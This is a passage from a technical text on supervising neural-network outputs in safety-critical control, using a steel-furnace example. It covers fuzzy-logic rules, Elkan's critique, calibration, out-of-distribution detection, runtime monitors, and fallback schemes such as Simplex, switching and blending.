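Taking the smaller value is also risky when the numbers are probabilities. If two things have probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability of both lies between p + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of *p* and *q*. The fuzzy rule always gives the top of this range. Suppose a furnace is safe to run only if ten parts are all sound, and each is sound with probability 0.9. The fuzzy rule gives 0.9 for the whole furnace, but if the parts fail independently, the true probability is 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

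Treating a fuzzy membership as a probability is a mistake, because repeated readings can then produce false certainty. If the melt stays at 1,560 °C for ten frames, its membership in HIGH is 0.6 in each. A program that treated these as ten independent pieces of evidence, each favouring "overheated" by 0.6 to 0.4, would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times. Starting from even odds, it would calculate a 98% probability of overheating, even though the temperature had not changed.

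### Calibrating the score

Calibration turns a score into a probability. A score is calibrated if the event occurs in a fraction *p* of the cases where the score equals *p*. To check this, engineers take labelled images that the network has not trained on, group them by score, and compare each group's average score with the share of its images that have a leak. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

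One common correction changes only the network's last step. The output neuron computes s(a), where *a* is the sum of its weighted inputs. Engineers replace s(a) with s(αa + β) and choose α and β to fit the labelled images. An α below 1 pulls the scores towards the middle, and β shifts them all up or down.

The shift can be large for rare hazards. Developers often train on equal numbers of images with and without a leak, because leaks would otherwise be almost absent from the training data. Suppose a score of 0.8 is calibrated for that balanced set, so the odds of a leak are 4 to 1. If only one image in 1,000 comes from a leaking furnace in service, the odds fall to 4 × 1/999, a probability of about 0.4%. The correct β is −6.9, the negative of the natural logarithm of 999. A 0.4% chance of water reaching molten steel may still justify an inspection, but an operator who reads the score as 80%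 will soon stop trusting the display.

Calibration is imprecise when it rests on only a few leaks. With four leaks in 1,000 images, the true rate could easily be 1 in 1,000 or 10 in 1,000. Even perfect calibration may not help the supervisor. If 1 in 1,000 images showed a leak, a network that returned 0.001 for every image would be perfectly calibrated, but the supervisor couldn't tell which images were more likely to show leaks. Calibration also holds only for conditions like those in the labelled images, so dust on the lens can spoil it without visibly changing the scores. A good record is no substitute for calibration, because a figure such as the 0.9 in Yen's hostility record summarises past performance and isn't the probability that the latest output is right.

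When a network estimates a quantity, engineers can calibrate a range around the estimate. If the probe reading falls within 15 °C of the estimate in 90% of comparable cases, the supervisor can run its rules at both ends of that range. For an estimate of 1,560 °C, the furnace rules give a concern of 45 at 1,545 °C and 67 at 1,575 °C.

### Elkan's criticism of fuzzy logic

The computer scientist Charles Elkan doubted that the logic behind such rules was sound. *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, 1993), a conference paper, presented his criticism, and a revised version opened the 1994 magazine debate. The best-known part of his criticism is a proof that fuzzy logic reduces to ordinary logic with only two truth values.

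The proof assumes that "and", "or" and "not" work as Zadeh defined them, and that certain sentences which are equivalent in ordinary logic must have equal degrees of truth. Elkan used "not (A and not B)" and "B, or neither A nor B", two ways of writing "if A then B". A teaching note, the University of Edinburgh's *elkan feedback*, suggests trying A at 1/4 and B at 1/3. The first sentence is then 3/4 true and the second 2/3, so these values cannot occur if the two must be equal. Elkan showed that the requirement leaves only cases in which B has the same degree as A, or one minus that degree. Because this applies to every pair of statements, the whole system can have only two degrees of truth, which are 0 and 1 if any statement is completely false.

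Most of the replies attacked the second assumption. Elkan's equivalence requires "B or not B" to be fully true, a requirement fuzzy logic deliberately drops. At 1,560 °C, "HIGH or not HIGH" is true only to degree 0.6. Dubois, Prade and Smets wrote that the equivalence has nothing to do with fuzzy logic, and Ruspini wrote that Elkan had merely found that fuzzy and classical logic are different systems. A reviewer of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001) called the result almost obvious. It remained contentious even so, and Bělohlávek and Klir gave simpler proofs to clarify its meaning in *On Elkan's theorems* (2007).

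The critics are right about the theorem, but Elkan answered that engineers might use such equivalences without noticing, for instance when they simplify a rule base to make it run faster. For example, in ordinary logic the condition "the temperature is HIGH, or it is not HIGH but the pressure is RISING" shortens to "the temperature is HIGH or the pressure is RISING". With HIGH at 0.5 and RISING at 0.9, the original holds to degree 0.5 and the short version to degree 0.9, so a routine simplification could nearly double the strength of a safety rule.

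Elkan also argued that fixed operations cannot handle uncertain evidence. If the evidence that a melon is red inside has strength 0.5 and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8, fuzzy logic supports "watermelon" to degree 0.5. Elkan thought the answer should be higher, because the two signs reinforce each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets objected that probability theory would not give a higher figure for two conditions that must both hold. Garcia suggested writing each sign as a separate rule. *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?* rejects Elkan's collapse argument but comes close to his view on the underlying principle, proving that no scheme can always work out the uncertainty of a compound statement from the uncertainties of its parts.

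Elkan thought fuzzy logic had succeeded in industry despite these weaknesses because of how the controllers were designed. They typically had fewer than 100 rules, often fewer than 20. The rules went directly from sensor readings to actuator settings, so no rule used another's conclusion as a premise, and engineers tuned the numbers until the controller worked. In his view, any other numerical rules might have worked as well. Berenji replied that so few rules suffice because each fuzzy set covers a wide range and the controller interpolates between sets. Berenji added that newer controllers did reason in several stages. Elkan had also found no fuzzy expert system in real use for tasks such as diagnosis. Opponents cited Cadiag-2, a medical program, but Elkan said it was still in clinical trials. In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk later rejected the division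 between controllers and expert systems, but held that supporters still needed to make a positive case for using fuzzy logic to model vagueness and uncertainty.

A small interpreting supervisor avoids much of this. The two furnace rules don't form a chain, and nobody needs to derive theorems from them. Unlike an ordinary fuzzy controller, however, the supervisor takes a network's estimate as its main input. That estimate may be wrong, so the supervisor has to deal with uncertainty as well as vague words. Engineers also get few chances to discover that a rule for a rare hazard is wrong, whereas they can tune a fuzzy controller on thousands of ordinary runs.

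In an old experiment that Chandrasekaran recounted in the debate, Cooper and Clancey made the certainty figures in the medical expert system MYCIN much coarser and ran the same cases again. The program did as well as before, because its rules supported the right conclusions strongly and by several routes. A furnace designer could similarly test how much the exact memberships matter by rounding them all to the nearest quarter and rerunning past incidents. If the alarms change, the rule base depends on distinctions that nobody can justify.

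### How much the rules explain

When concern reaches 56, the supervisor can show why: the temperature is HIGH to degree 0.6, the pressure is RISING to degree 0.5, and rule 1 outweighs rule 2. An operator can check each step. But these steps start from the network's temperature estimate of 1,560 °C, and no rule explains how the network got that figure from the image.

The chemical plant system of Naderpour and Lu, in *Supporting Situation Awareness Using Neural Network and Expert System*, has the same limit. A network turns the readings of 11 sensors into signals for six hazards, and rules attach advice to each signal. For high temperature in the first reactor, the rule lists poor cooling or a low input level as possible causes, a shutdown, release or explosion as consequences, and switching to the backup cooling pump as a remedy. This advice is helpful if the reactor is hot, but it doesn't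 explain why the network gave the signal. The listed causes are those of overheating in general, so they would also appear on the screen after a false signal.

The supervisor therefore explains a false reading as clearly as a true one. For the 1,420 °C that the network reported through a dusty lens, it would report a concern of 0 and explain that the temperature is NORMAL. The explanation may even do harm if it persuades an operator who would have distrusted the number alone.

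Designers can make more of the system's reasoning visible by using several smaller networks with outputs that people can check. If separate modules report the colour of the flame, the amount of smoke and the crust on the melt, the supervisor can use a rule to infer that the melt is hot from the white flame and the missing crust, both of which an operator at the window can confirm. However, each module remains opaque, and reducing the image to three features discards everything else in it.

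Rules explain even less when they are only one of several modules that decide the answer. In Pham and Oztemel's system, two networks that strongly agree can outvote the rule-based module. When this happens, the module's reasoning is still readable, but it supports an answer that the system rejected.

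## How does the supervisor decide whether to trust an output?

The supervisor explains a false reading as clearly as a true one, so it also needs tests for whether to use a reading. It can test the image before the network processes it, or the estimate afterwards. Kurd and Kelly's *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* cites a 1999 work by Venema for an example of each. A gating network receives data only from a part of the input space where engineers have validated it. A guarded network receives all data, but a monitor checks that the network's behaviour doesn't differ too much from what engineers expect.

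Kurd and Kelly suggested gating to tolerate faulty inputs and guarding to prevent hazardous outputs. If smoke fills the steel furnace, gating stops the image from reaching the network, so there is no estimate. Guarding lets the network produce an estimate and blocks it if it is, say, 900 °C. A designer can use both, in which case the input check comes first.

### Comparing the image with the training data

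*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) identified novel inputs, which differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of errors. It described a numerical procedure for measuring novelty and examined how the reliability of a network's outputs depends on it. The test case was a network for monitoring oil pipelines. Such pipelines carry mixtures of oil, water and gas, and the aim was to monitor the flow non-invasively (*Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines*, 1995).

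Nabney and colleagues used the density of the training data to judge where a network is reliable, because the region that the data cover has no clear edge when there are many inputs. The data constrain the network's behaviour where they are dense, but hardly at all where they are sparse. Nabney and colleagues concluded that safety-critical networks should have a monitor for novel inputs.

A simple version for the furnace describes each image by its average brightness *x*, on a scale from 0 to 255. The density at *x* is then the average, over all training images, of

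exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2h²),

where xᵢ is the brightness of training image *i* and *h* sets how far its influence reaches. With *h* = 5, a training image of exactly the same brightness contributes 1 to the average, and one that differs by 20 contributes only about 0.0003. If someone points a floodlight at the camera, the image is brighter than anything in the training data and its density is close to zero. Engineers might set the threshold so that the check rejects the 1% of ordinary images with the lowest density.

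A check on average brightness alone would miss a cracked window that leaves the average unchanged. More measurements help, but the number of training images needed to cover every combination grows very quickly. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used four measurements for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are). Their check rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training data. They then degraded 2,212 test images in several ways. With moderate defocus blur, the check rejected every image, including the 58% on which the network was still right. With moderate "frosted" blur, which is closer to the effect of dirt on a furnace window, it rejected only about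 16% of the images on which the network failed.

Researchers now usually call this task out-of-distribution detection. Most current methods use signals from the network itself. Some measure how uncertain the network is about its answer, and others measure how far the activity in its later layers is from the activity the training data produced. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measurement reveals whether an input is foreign. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as one of them, because it never had to learn what aeroplanes look like. In one of their experiments, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs much as it represented cats, and a distance-based detector scored 0.537 at picking out the dogs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Methods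 based on uncertainty can also mistake an ordinary image for a foreign one, because an ambiguous image can make the network uncertain.

Detection works mostly when the input is very different from the normal data. With a collection of everyday photographs as the normal data, the method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) wrongly accepted 0.01% of handwritten digits but 60% of the photographs from a similar collection. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They searched a standard test set with 1,000 classes for photographs that belonged to none of them and found 655, including one of a Denison barb, a kind of fish, labelled "electric ray". When they set each detector to accept 95% of ordinary images, every combination of network and detector also accepted at least 51% of these 655. A furnace supervisor would therefore probably detect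 that the camera has come loose and is filming the ceiling, but it could not be relied on to detect an unfamiliar kind of slag.

The criticism by Li and colleagues is less damaging to a supervisor than to the field it addresses, because a supervisor needs to know whether an output is wrong, and the origin of the input is only a clue to that. Networks often handle unfamiliar inputs well and sometimes fail on familiar ones, which Dario and colleagues call in-distribution errors. The network's own confidence can also mislead a supervisor. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) studied a network that detects road users in laser scans of the road. They paired scans in which the network had missed somebody with scans in which it had not. Confidence was lower for the scan with the miss in only 44% of pairs, which is worse than chance. This is probably because crowded scenes produce more misses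 but also contain more objects, at least one of which the network detects with high confidence. An object that the network misses entirely may have no confidence score at all.

Error bars, which show a range of likely values around an estimate, should widen where the training data are sparse. The developers of Questar, the sleep monitor that Nabney and colleagues assessed, built error bars for their models, but these were not robust because they generalised poorly to new data.

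### Testing the estimate

A range check is the simplest test of an output. If the furnace never runs outside 1,300 to 1,700 °C, the supervisor rejects any estimate beyond those limits. This catches a corrupted number or a dead camera that produces an estimate of 0 °C, but it misses any error that stays within the normal range.

A rate check compares successive estimates. Suppose the melt cannot warm or cool by more than 8 °C per second, and the estimate jumps from 1,560 to 1,610 °C in one second. Both values are within range, but the change is more than six times the physical maximum, so the supervisor rejects the new estimate. In practice the limit must also allow for the network's normal errors. If each estimate can be off by 5 °C either way, two estimates can differ by 10 °C even when the melt's temperature hasn't changed. Adding this to the 8 °C gives a sensible limit of 18 °C for one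 second, which the 50 °C jump still exceeds.

The program should compare each new estimate with the last value it accepted, not with the previous estimate. Otherwise, if the network keeps reporting an erroneous 1,610 °C, the check accepts it after one second because the estimate has stopped changing. Even with the right comparison, the check has to accept 1,610 °C after seven seconds, because a melt that was at 1,560 °C could have reached 1,616 °C by then. And if the 1,560 °C was the error, the supervisor has rejected a correct reading.

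The supervisor settles this with a second sensor, a thermocouple that reads 1,565 °C. It allows the two instruments to differ by up to 20 °C. The new estimate is 45 °C from the thermocouple reading, so this check also rejects it, and will keep doing so while the disagreement lasts. The reading also supports the old value of 1,560 °C, which is only 5 °C away.

If there is no second sensor, a physical model can partly replace one. For example, a program can use the fuel flow and the weight of the steel to calculate that the melt should have warmed by about 10 °C in the past minute. If the network's estimate rose by 50 °C, it is suspect. But the calculation starts from an earlier temperature and its errors add up, so it is much better at detecting sudden faults than slow ones.

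Other checks test whether a series of outputs makes sense over time. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes such a rule for a pedestrian-detection network in a simulated car. People don't vanish from the road at close range, so while a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead, the network must detect that person with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In one run, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, glare from a low sun made a pedestrian disappear from the output for 12 frames. The monitor responded to both.

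Across 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare and obstructions, the network failed in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. These are good results, but Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the network's output broke the same rule that the monitor enforces. The experiment therefore shows that the monitor applies its rule reliably, but provides much less evidence about failures the rule doesn't cover.

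### Errors that look normal

Now suppose dirt builds up on the camera window over two weeks, until the network reads 1,560 °C when the melt is really at 1,600 °C. The estimate is within range, and the error has grown by about 0.1 °C per hour, too slowly for any rate check to detect. The input check probably passes as well, because an even film of dirt makes a melt at 1,600 °C look like one at 1,560 °C behind clean glass, and the training data contain many such images. Only the comparison with the thermocouple detects the error. The thermocouple reads about 1,600 °C, so it differs from the network's estimate by about 40 °C, twice the permitted amount. The comparison would have raised the alarm after about a week, when the error passed 20 °C.

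To catch a plausible error like this one, the supervisor needs information that the network's output does not contain. Steady readings of 1,560 °C might come from a sound network and a melt at 1,560 °C, or from a dirty window and a melt at 1,600 °C. Because the readings are identical, any rule that uses only the output, however strict, must accept both cases or reject both.

The two failures that Yang and Wang's monitor missed were of this kind. The network had confidently classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, and that label is consistent as long as it stays the same from frame to frame. Yang and Wang called this a gap in the specification and proposed a new rule that the network must not label a true pedestrian as a statue. But to apply that rule on the road, the monitor would have to identify true pedestrians, which is the task it relies on the network to do.

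Adding independent sensors works for the furnace, but it is harder for tasks such as recognising objects in images, where, as Dario and colleagues note, there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network. A car could use radar to confirm that something is ahead, but radar is not much help in telling a pedestrian from a statue. Yatbaz and colleagues add that extra sensors used only for monitoring are not always worth their cost in production vehicles.

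A second sensor also has its own errors. If the thermocouple in the furnace wall lags five seconds behind the melt, a melt warming at 8 °C per second will be 40 °C hotter than the thermocouple reads, and the supervisor will reject a correct estimate. If the thermocouple drifts, the supervisor can detect the disagreement but not identify the faulty instrument. A third sensor would allow a majority vote, at further expense. A second camera behind the same dirty window would give the same wrong temperature as the first.

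A supervisor can also use the conditions in which the network is working, a source of outside information that is easier to obtain. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) does this with a supervisor made of fuzzy rules. The program learned ten rules that use the weather, the type of street, the time of day, and image properties such as brightness and contrast to predict when a car's object detector would miss something. Each rule has a typical image that an engineer can inspect. Two of the rules marked conditions in which the detector was unreliable, one of them a dark city street on a clear night.

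The researchers excluded those two sets of conditions and tested the monitor on the rest. It flagged none of the misses that could have led to a collision with a stopped car, and it wrongly rejected 3% of images. A neural network trained for the same job flagged about 85% of the dangerous misses but wrongly rejected 77% of images, which is only a little better than rejecting images at random. The test included only about a dozen dangerous misses, so these figures are rough. Salvi and colleagues argued that excluding the bad conditions left little danger for their monitor to remove. That may be so, but it doesn't support their conclusion that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than its rivals did. Rules about conditions can show that errors are more common at night, but they give little indication of which night-time images contain errors.

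### Keeping a reliability score

All these checks judge one output or a short series. Yen proposed fuzzy rules that judge the network over a longer period, using the reliability score in the system's record of each network. Two example rules say, in effect:

- IF a bidirectional associative memory produces UNSATISFACTORY classifications, THEN lower its reliability SLIGHTLY.
- IF any network's reliability is VERY LOW, THEN set the goal of finding and repairing the fault, with a priority that matches the degree to which the condition holds.

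A bidirectional associative memory is a network that stores patterns and responds to an input by settling on one of them. If engineers store too many patterns, or patterns that are too similar, the network can settle on one that nobody stored. Engineers fix this by removing some of the patterns, which makes the rest easier to tell apart.

The same scheme would work for the dirty window. Suppose the supervisor compares the camera with the thermocouple once an hour and lowers the network's score by 0.02 whenever they clearly disagree. After ten disagreements, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the lowest acceptable value in Yen's example record. If VERY LOW has membership 0 at 0.7 and 1 at 0.5, a score of 0.6 gives the repair a priority of 0.5. The system can then request a window cleaning before the error gets much worse, but a single odd reading won't trigger a request.

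The score depends on something outside the network to judge which results are unsatisfactory. Without the thermocouple, the network behind the dirty window would keep its score of 0.9. The score also responds slowly by design, so it cannot replace the check on each estimate. Yen's example rules do not include a way for a network to regain its score after a repair.

### Trading misses for false alarms

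Every check needs a threshold, and loosening it makes the supervisor reject fewer good estimates but accept more bad ones. Suppose that, with a clean window, the difference between camera and thermocouple follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10 °C. With a tolerance of 20 °C, the supervisor rejects about 4.6% of good estimates. When dirt makes the network read 40 °C too low, the supervisor misses about 2.3% of the bad ones. Raising the tolerance to 30 °C cuts false alarms to 0.3% but raises misses to 16%. Lowering it to 10 °C nearly eliminates misses, but the supervisor then rejects almost a third of good estimates.

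More precise instruments reduce both false alarms and misses. If the standard deviation were 5 °C, a tolerance of 20 °C would give fewer than one of each in 10,000 readings. Perception networks rarely have a check nearly this precise.

Yatbaz and colleagues measured the trade-off for their monitor, which checks a road-user detector's internal activity over four successive scans for signs of trouble. In the test data, the detector missed at least one road user in the path ahead in about 15% of scans. The table shows the monitor's results at different thresholds. The last two columns give figures calculated for 1,000 scans, or a little over eight minutes of driving.

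| Bad scans caught | Sound scans rejected | Bad scans let through, per 1,000 | Sound scans rejected, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 76 | 203 |
| 80% | 50% | 31 | 425 |
| 90% | 64% | 15 | 544 |
| 95% | 76% | 8 | 643 |
| 99% | at least 92% | 2 | at least 779 |

Even at the most lenient of these settings, only about one alarm in four is correct, and at the strictest the monitor rejects nearly everything. Yatbaz and colleagues concluded that such a monitor should supplement other evidence rather than raise alarms on its own.

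Combining several monitors doesn't necessarily help. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues placed three in series. One used the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it was on a normal approach, one was the novelty check on the image, and one looked for unusual activity inside the network. On the undegraded test images, the detector was wrong in about 20% of cases. Together the monitors rejected 41% of the images. They caught 48% of the errors but wrongly rejected 31% of all images. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Most of the improvement over chance came from the monitor of the network's internal activity. The other two, on their own, caught hardly more errors than random rejection would have.

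How many false alarms a system can tolerate depends on how much harm each one does. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates this limit for a monitor that catches 88% of a robot's failures. The monitor would do more good than harm only if it interrupted no more than about 1% of successful attempts. The design target was 5%, and the actual rate was 7.25%. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tested a stricter threshold for rejecting a car's planned manoeuvres in a driving simulation. Collisions fell from two to one in 34 routes, too small a change to prove much, while routes on which the car ran out of time rose from two to eight.

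Some systems adjust the threshold as they run to follow changing conditions. How well this works depends on which data they use. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compares two versions of a monitor for robots. When the threshold adapted only to successful attempts, the monitor caught 94% of failures and gave false alarms on 8.2% of successes. When the threshold adapted to every attempt, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures. On the furnace, a tolerance that adapted to every reading would widen a little each day as the window got dirtier, until a 40 °C difference between the camera and the thermocouple counted as normal.

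## What does the supervisor do when an output fails its checks?

Rejecting an output leaves a gap, because the fuel valve has to be in some position whether or not the supervisor trusts the camera. Designers have four main ways to fill it:

- A *veto* blocks the output and puts nothing in its place.
- *Switching* hands control to a fallback controller.
- *Blending* mixes the network's command with the fallback's, in proportion to how far the supervisor trusts the network.
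- *Retraining* changes the network so that it makes the mistake less often.

Many designs combine these responses. Retraining is too slow to deal with the output that prompted it, so something else has to control the plant while the network retrains.

### Veto

A veto is enough when doing nothing is safe, as it usually is in railway signalling. An interlocking is the system that sets the points and signals of a station so that no two trains get conflicting routes. Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, describe an electronic interlocking that Alcatel Austria began developing in 1985. To meet the safety requirements, its engineers built two channels to different designs. One is conventional software that works out the commands. The other is the "safety bag", an expert system that Klein described in 1991, which checks what the conventional software does. An interlocking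 rule for such a checker might read:

- IF a route is locked for one train AND a requested route needs the same points, THEN refuse the requested route.

The checker only has to recognise dangerous commands, which is a much smaller job than planning routes. The second design also protects against mistakes in the program. Elektra's triplicated hardware keeps the system running when a computer breaks down, but it can't catch these mistakes because all three copies of the program contain them.

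When the checker refuses a route, the signal stays red and the train waits. Thales' product page *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90* lists Elektra at safety integrity level 4, the highest grade, though this applies to the interlocking as a whole. Elektra is a limited precedent for neural networks because the software under supervision follows a specification, and the rules use facts such as the position of the points, which equipment on the track reports directly, without any need for image recognition.

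If the furnace valve is 70% open and the supervisor vetoes a request for 90%, the valve stays at 70%, which may still be too much. The designer therefore has to specify a default position for the valve. A vetoed estimate needs a default too. If the supervisor discards a judgement that scrap is wet, the rule engine must not treat the missing fact as "not wet". The rule should require a positive finding that the scrap is dry.

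### A fallback that taught the network

In an early robot design, the fallback rules were also used to train the network. Handelman, Lane and Gelfand (1989), in *Integrating neural networks and knowledge-based systems for robotic control*, modelled their simulated tennis swing on the way people acquire motor skills. They divided control of the arm into three levels: low-level reflexes, "reflex modulators", and a rule-based execution monitor, which supervises, trains and evaluates the network. The network is trained on swings that the monitor makes using only rules. If the arm or its surroundings later change so much that the network needs retraining, the monitor switches back to the rules.

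*Integrating neural networks and knowledge-based systems for intelligent robotic control* (Handelman, Lane and Gelfand, 1990) gives a fuller account and identifies the network as a cerebellar model articulation controller. This type of network stores what it learns in many small, overlapping regions of the input, so a correction in one region barely affects the others, which suits a system designed for retraining. According to *Integrating Knowledge-Based System and Neural Network Techniques for Robotic Skill Acquisition* (1989), the rule-based system also operates the arm while the network is learning, so the task can continue.

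The network can keep learning after it has copied its teacher. In *Can robots learn like people do?*, Lane, Handelman and Gelfand (1990) used reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards, to improve the networks' performance once they could control the system. The rules may then be worse at the task than the network they replace, but the designer knows how they behave.

The monitor responds only after performance has become poor. That is acceptable for a simulated swing, because a bad swing does no harm and the arm can try again. On the furnace, the melt may already be too hot to save by the time poor performance is detected.

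### Simplex

The Simplex architecture is designed to switch before that point. Lui Sha and colleagues originally developed it to let factories upgrade their software without stopping production. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a research department that improved a product's yield and quality in a pilot plant. The line manager did not want the improvement, because the last change to the control code had shut down the process and cost thousands of dollars.

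The usual protection, several computers that vote, made upgrades harder. If a plant upgrades one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, however good the new software is. If it upgrades two and the new software has a bug, those two can outvote the old one with a wrong answer.

In Simplex, the new software controls the plant while a trusted safety controller stands by. The two may issue different commands as long as each keeps the plant within its requirements. The new software can communicate with the rest of the system only through the safety unit, so the safety unit is a wrapper. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea with an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller has to keep balanced upright. They invited audience members to modify the controller while it was running and to insert any bugs they liked. The changes could improve control of the pendulum but not degrade it.

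Sha explains the principle with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly, but cannot verify a complicated fast one. They allow the fast program only to rearrange the items in a list, not to change, add or delete any. They then check whether the list is in order, which takes a single pass. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

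Control commands are harder to check, because nobody can say whether 48% is the "correct" opening for a fuel valve. Sha instead checks whether the system would still be within its stability margin after the command. Simplex rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others without confirming that they are correct.

This partly solves the problem of errors that look normal. The supervisor no longer has to recognise a wrong command, as long as it has accurate information about the state of the plant and what the fallback can do from there. It doesn't help if the network also supplies the state. The melt's temperature, for example, has to come from the thermocouple, because if it came from the camera network, a dirty window would defeat the switching rule too.

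Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. According to Sha, such a design must guarantee that faults in the complex software do not corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly by itself.

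### When to switch

The melt can keep warming after the supervisor cuts the fuel. Suppose it may warm by 4 °C per second for another 10 seconds, or 40 °C in all. If the limit is 1,650 °C, the supervisor has to cut the fuel by 1,610 °C. Cutting it at 1,640 °C is too late, even though the melt is still within the limit at that point.

In practice the switch has to come earlier. With the fuel on, the melt can warm by 8 °C between one-second checks, and a five-second lag in the thermocouple can add another 40 °C. The supervisor would then have to switch at a reading of 1,610 − 8 − 40 = 1,562 °C. A faster thermocouple would recover most of that margin.

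The general form of the rule uses the plant's state *x*, the set of quantities that determine what it can do next. Engineers look for a function V(x) with two properties:

- Every state with V(x) ≤ 1 is within all the safety limits.
- If the fallback takes over in a state with V(x) ≤ 1, V stays at or below 1 from then on.

The states with V(x) ≤ 1 form the recoverable set. At every step, the supervisor uses a model to predict the state the network's command would lead to, and accepts the command only if that state is in the set. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and the second property keeps the plant in the set. If the model is right and the plant starts in the set, the plant stays there whatever the network does.

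For the furnace, the temperature *T* is not a sufficient description of the state, because a melt at 1,610 °C gets hotter after the fuel is cut. Let *h* be the rise still to come if the supervisor cuts the fuel now, and let

V = (T + h − 1,550) / 100.

At 1,610 °C with *h* = 40, *V* is exactly 1. After the cut, *h* falls by one degree for every degree that *T* rises, so *V* does not increase. A melt at 1,630 °C over a small flame, with only 10 °C still to come (*h* = 10), has *V* = 0.9, so it is still recoverable even though it is hotter.

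*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applies the rule to neural networks in three simulations. In one, a network steers a small rover between obstacles, and the fallback starts by braking as hard as possible. The rover travels v²/2a before it stops, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, that is 0.2 m. The paper adds a safety distance of 0.2 m and another 0.01 m for anything that might stick out between two sensor beams. The fallback must therefore take over before an obstacle is closer than 0.41 m at top speed, or 0.26 m at half speed.

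The second simulation was an inverted pendulum on a cart. Here V is a quadratic function of the cart's position and speed and the rod's angle and angular speed, so the recoverable set is a four-dimensional ellipsoid. A standard optimisation method computes the fallback controller and the ellipsoid together. The third simulation was an artificial pancreas, which resembles the furnace because insulin keeps working after the pump stops and the controller cannot counteract an overdose. The supervisor simulates what would happen with the pump off, and switches before the patient's blood glucose could fall below 4 mmol/L.

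A recoverable set that is too small makes the fallback intervene unnecessarily. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise earlier backup controllers for this and for guaranteeing only that the plant will recover eventually. Their method looks for the largest set it can find and limits the recovery time by requiring V to shrink by at least a fixed fraction α at each step. After *n* steps, V is at most (1 − α)ⁿ times its starting value. With α = 0.2, it falls from 1 to below 0.1 within 11 steps.

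All of these guarantees depend on the model of the plant. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex may fail when a physical fault changes how the plant behaves. If the furnace's fuel valve sticks at 10% open, the temperature may rise by more than 40 °C after the supervisor orders the fuel off, so giving that order at 1,610 °C may be too late.

### Switching back

In the original Simplex, a controller that had issued an unsafe command stayed off until someone re-enabled it. If a network makes only occasional mistakes, leaving it off after each one loses a lot of performance. But returning control to the network automatically can cause rapid switching. If the furnace supervisor switches at 1,610 °C in both directions, the fallback cuts the fuel, the melt cools to 1,609 °C, the network takes over and adds fuel, and the fallback cuts it again. This repeated switching wears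 out the valve and prevents both controllers from working properly.

One remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the fallback takes over at 1,610 °C but returns control only below, say, 1,580 °C. Phan and colleagues did this with the rover, returning control to the network only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. From that distance, the rover could not reach the switching point for several steps, even at top speed. For the pendulum and the pancreas, they instead simulated the next 10 steps under the network's control and returned control only if those steps would not trigger another switch. This method requires a model that is accurate over all 10 steps.

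A designer can also require the fallback to stay in control for a minimum time. The network must have no such minimum, because it would delay a necessary switch to the fallback.

Rapid switching can cause instability, which is worse than a worn valve. Adhikary and Dey note that switching between controllers can produce unstable behaviour even when each controller is stable on its own. Each controller reduces its own V but may increase the other's, so a badly timed sequence can drive the plant further from its target at every change. They therefore allow switches between controllers only if they have shown that the combined system still recovers at the required rate.

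### Blending

Switching can also make the command jump. If the network requests 80% fuel and the fallback 30%, the valve moves by 50 percentage points at once. Blending avoids this by using a weighted average:

command = w × network + (1 − w) × fallback,

where *w* is the supervisor's trust in the network, from 0 to 1. With a trust of 0.6, the command is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60% fuel. As trust falls, the valve closes gradually.

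However, a network that the supervisor partly distrusts still has a large influence on the output. If more than 40% fuel would overheat the melt, the 60% blend is unsafe, even though the fallback's 30% was safe. Trust would have to fall to 0.2 to bring the blend down to 40%.

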